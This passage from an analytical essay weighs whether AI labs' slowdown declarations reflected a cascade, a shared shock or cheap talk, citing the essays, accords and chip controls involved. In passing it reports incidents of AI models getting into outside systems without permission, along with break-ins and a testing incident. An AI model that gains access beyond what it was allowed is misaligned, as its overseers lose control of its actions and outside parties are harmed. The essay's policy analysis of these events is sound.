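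Xu's condition depends on how advanced Chinese AI is, not on how many others have slowed, so it is not a threshold in Granovetter's sense. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's limit. While the United States is well ahead, its labs can slow down and keep their lead, but Chinese developers see no reason to slow. If China catches up, its developers may become willing, but American labs will no longer have a lead that lets them slow down alone. The two sides could then slow down only together, and chip controls designed to keep China behind would postpone that moment.

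### A cascade, a shared shock or cheap talk

Each of three explanations for the September declarations predicts something different.

| | Threshold cascade | Response to a shared shock | Cheap talk or a bid for favourable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When labs speak** | After seeing others speak | At about the same time, whether or not others have spoken | When lawmakers are about to act |
| **What labs give up** | More as others join | Whatever their own incidents and tests call for | Little, or only what hurts rivals more |
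| **Who stays out** | Parties still waiting for more to join | Parties that the shock did not reach | Parties that the rules would hurt |

The declarations themselves look most like a cascade. OpenAI had disclosed the break-ins nearly eight weeks earlier, but the other three leaders backed a slower pace only after Amodei did, and all three mentioned him. However, the order in which they spoke reveals little about their thresholds. Hassabis spoke last even though he had said in January that he would back a pause if everyone joined.

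Outside evaluation may also have spread from one lab to the others. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times. Within 17 days, all six signatories of the White House accord had accepted outside auditors in principle. But the accord calls for less than the employee-like access Anthropic promised, and the companies may have been responding to the president, who had brought them together, rather than to Anthropic's example.

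In his second essay, Amodei gives another reason labs might copy one another. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would let a good practice spread even among labs that care only about hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other labs a false impression of its importance. This is preference falsification again, this time in favour of safety. Competition for recruits seems less likely to spread a slowdown, because researchers who want to work on the most capable models may not be drawn to a lab that is holding those models back.

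The costly acts look more like responses to a shared shock than like a cascade. The labs gave failed tests, security and alignment as their reasons, and none made its sacrifice conditional on another's. Altman had already decided to keep OpenAI private when Amodei published his essay. Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because of the break-ins and because of how fast AI had begun to improve itself. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident during testing.

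澎湃新闻's *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026), a Chinese news article, also traces the leaders' change of tone to a series of incidents with AI agents, followed by a public warning from a former Anthropic employee. A shared shock would also help explain China's refusal, since Xu said people there feel the danger less. But China had other reasons to refuse, above all the chip controls.

The contrast between June and September suggests that the shock and the essay both mattered. After Anthropic's June call, OpenAI insisted that governments should decide, but Altman supported Amodei's September essay within two and a half hours. The break-ins, the employees' statement and faster progress in AI came between the two, and may have lowered the labs' thresholds enough for one public declaration to bring in the rest. However, Anthropic had also changed its offer. In June it asked several labs in several countries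 to stop together, whereas in September it took a first step alone and asked the others to agree only that AI should advance more slowly. Either the intervening events or the new offer could have won more support, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

The strongest evidence for cheap talk is the weakness of the joint agreements. Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call limits how fast anyone develops AI. The timing also suited the labs. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pleading with Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye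 oversight* that the second essay came just as the Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress. But the timing is weak evidence of cheap talk, because the incidents that alarmed the labs had alarmed politicians too.

Anthropic also had a lead to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. OpenAI's sacrifice was also smaller than it first appeared, because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors while putting off its own public offering.

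But a company that wanted rules only to protect itself would probably ask for different ones. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks complying with it should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Those positions would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws and expensive lawsuits. Chip controls fit the charge of self-interest better, since they would hurt Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm.

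The accord and the Paris Call are therefore easy to explain as cheap talk, but Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's shelved model are not. Those sacrifices do not amount to a cascade, because neither company presented its own as a response to the other's. It is too early to rule one out, though, because Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period only on 30 November, and other labs could hardly have matched them before then.

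A better test will come in January, when Anthropic will either begin training its next model or extend the delay. Amodei has said the decision will depend on the company's progress in safety and security. If another lab adopted a waiting period and gave Anthropic's as the reason, that would be the first clear case of one lab slowing down because another had. If Anthropic instead dropped its waiting period because no other lab had adopted one, the slowdown would have failed to spread beyond the first lab.
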